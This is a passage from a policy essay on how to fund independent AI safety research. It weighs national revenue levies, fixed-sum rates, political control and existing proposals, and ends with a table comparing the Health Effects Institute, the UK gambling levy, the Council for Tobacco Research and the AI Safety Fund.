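Britain can charge a foreign betting site because the site needs a British licence to serve British customers, but AI companies need no such licence. A company could avoid a levy based on where it has its headquarters by booking sales through a subsidiary elsewhere, so most countries would do better to charge for sales to customers within their borders. The tax authority would still need reliable records of where those customers are, and a multinational bank could buy its AI subscriptions through an office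 in a country with no levy.

One country acting alone would raise much less than the $1.35 billion in the table. If British customers accounted for 4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, a British levy of 1% would bring in about $54 million, or £40 million. That would be nearly twice what British programmes may now give outside researchers each year. The United States has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services, and it might respond to an AI levy in the same way.

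A group of countries could agree on a common rate and a single fund, which would leave companies fewer places to move their sales. But some governments would probably stay out, use the research without paying and hope to attract investment.

### Growth and political control

A levy on AI companies' revenue, like donations of their shares, would bring researchers less money when the industry shrank. Whoever runs the programme would therefore have a mild reason to dislike findings that could shrink the industry, even though no company could punish a particular researcher.

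A government could reduce both problems by fixing the sum and letting the rate vary. To raise $200 million from revenue of $135 billion, it would charge about 0.15%. The rate would fall to about 0.07% if revenue doubled and rise to about 0.3% if revenue halved. Universities could then plan several years ahead, and the programme would not receive a sudden $1.35 billion that it could not spend well.

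A levy shifts influence from companies to ministers. The Gambling Commission distributes the gambling levy money "under the strategic direction of the government", and ministers will formally review the system within five years, according to Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm. A future government could cut the share for research. It could also reduce ordinary research grants by as much as the levy brings in, which would leave researchers no better off.

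Companies could still lobby over the rate, and a government that wanted AI investment might listen. One protection would be to pay the levy into an institute with committees like HEI's, so that ministers could set the total but not choose the studies. Nobody appears to have combined a levy with such an institute in AI.

### What people have actually proposed

No country appears to charge AI companies a levy reserved for safety research. Ramzanali's list of 34 options covers data centres, chips, data, revenue and automation, but has no separate entry for a safety research levy. Most American proposals are about jobs. One bill would tax tokens to pay for work and public services, and Senators Wyden and Warren want to use new taxes on data centres or AI companies partly to help workers, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that taxes on "relevant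 companies" could help finance a universal basic income, Fortune reported in June.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest charge, a one-time tax of 50% of the biggest AI companies' shares. A public fund would hold the shares and make yearly payments to Americans, the tax journalist Leddy reported. The fund's commissioners would have to promote public safety, among other goals, so they might support safety research, but the plan is mainly about sharing wealth.

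The chief executive of the French developer Mistral suggested a European levy of 1% to 1.5% on sales of AI models, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. The levy would support cultural industries and give AI companies more certainty in copyright disputes. So at least one developer finds a rate of this size tolerable when it gets something in return.

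Eyal and Arbel propose something closer to a safety levy. Their plan, summarised in TaxProf Blog (2025), would give tax credits for safety research and for buying safe AI products. Companies that broke the rules would pay rising tax penalties, and the government would spend the proceeds on public research into AI safety. But this income would shrink as companies broke fewer rules, so a university could hardly use it to promise a doctoral student four years of funding.

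A commentary in The Asset lists safety research as one possible use of an earmarked AI tax, alongside electricity grids, education technology and worker training. Because these uses would compete for the same money, the law would need to set a fixed percentage for safety research, as the gambling levy does for research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) proposes that taxpayers subsidize companies instead, through a 25% tax credit for their own spending on AI security research and responsible development. A developer that spent $100 million would get $25 million back and still choose all the projects. This might increase safety work, but it would not make the research more independent of industry.

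Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would have independent evaluators help the Commerce Department judge whether a model was dangerous enough to halt, and AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The conflict of interest would be much smaller if the department collected a standard fee from every developer and assigned the evaluators itself.

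The 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety comes closest to a plan for a global fund. It called for states, philanthropists and companies to finance global funds for research on safety and verification, and for those funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research. It did not set contribution rates or specify who would choose the projects.

### The designs compared

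| | Health Effects Institute | Gambling levy | Council for Tobacco Research | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | EPA and vehicle makers, with smaller sponsors | Gambling operators, by law | Cigarette companies | Four AI companies, three philanthropic organisations and Jaan Tallinn |
| Who sets the questions? | The institute | UKRI, and the regulator for a small share | Scientific board, or lawyers for special projects | The Forum |
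| Who selects the projects? | Research Committee | UKRI | Scientific board, or lawyers for special projects | Meridian at first, now the Forum |
| Who controls publication? | The institute, which publishes all results | Researchers, under UKRI's terms | Researchers, according to the council's promise | No rule in the 2025 announcement |
| What if a company stops paying? | Other makers and the EPA remain | It cannot stop while it holds a licence and owes the levy | No public funder remains | The fund can run out |

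The Forum could adopt much of HEI's design without a law. It could appoint a new outside administrator, take company staff off the panel that scores proposals, and promise in advance to publish every result. A five-year funding commitment would also make it harder for a donor to leave after a bad result. Making unwilling companies pay would require a government levy.
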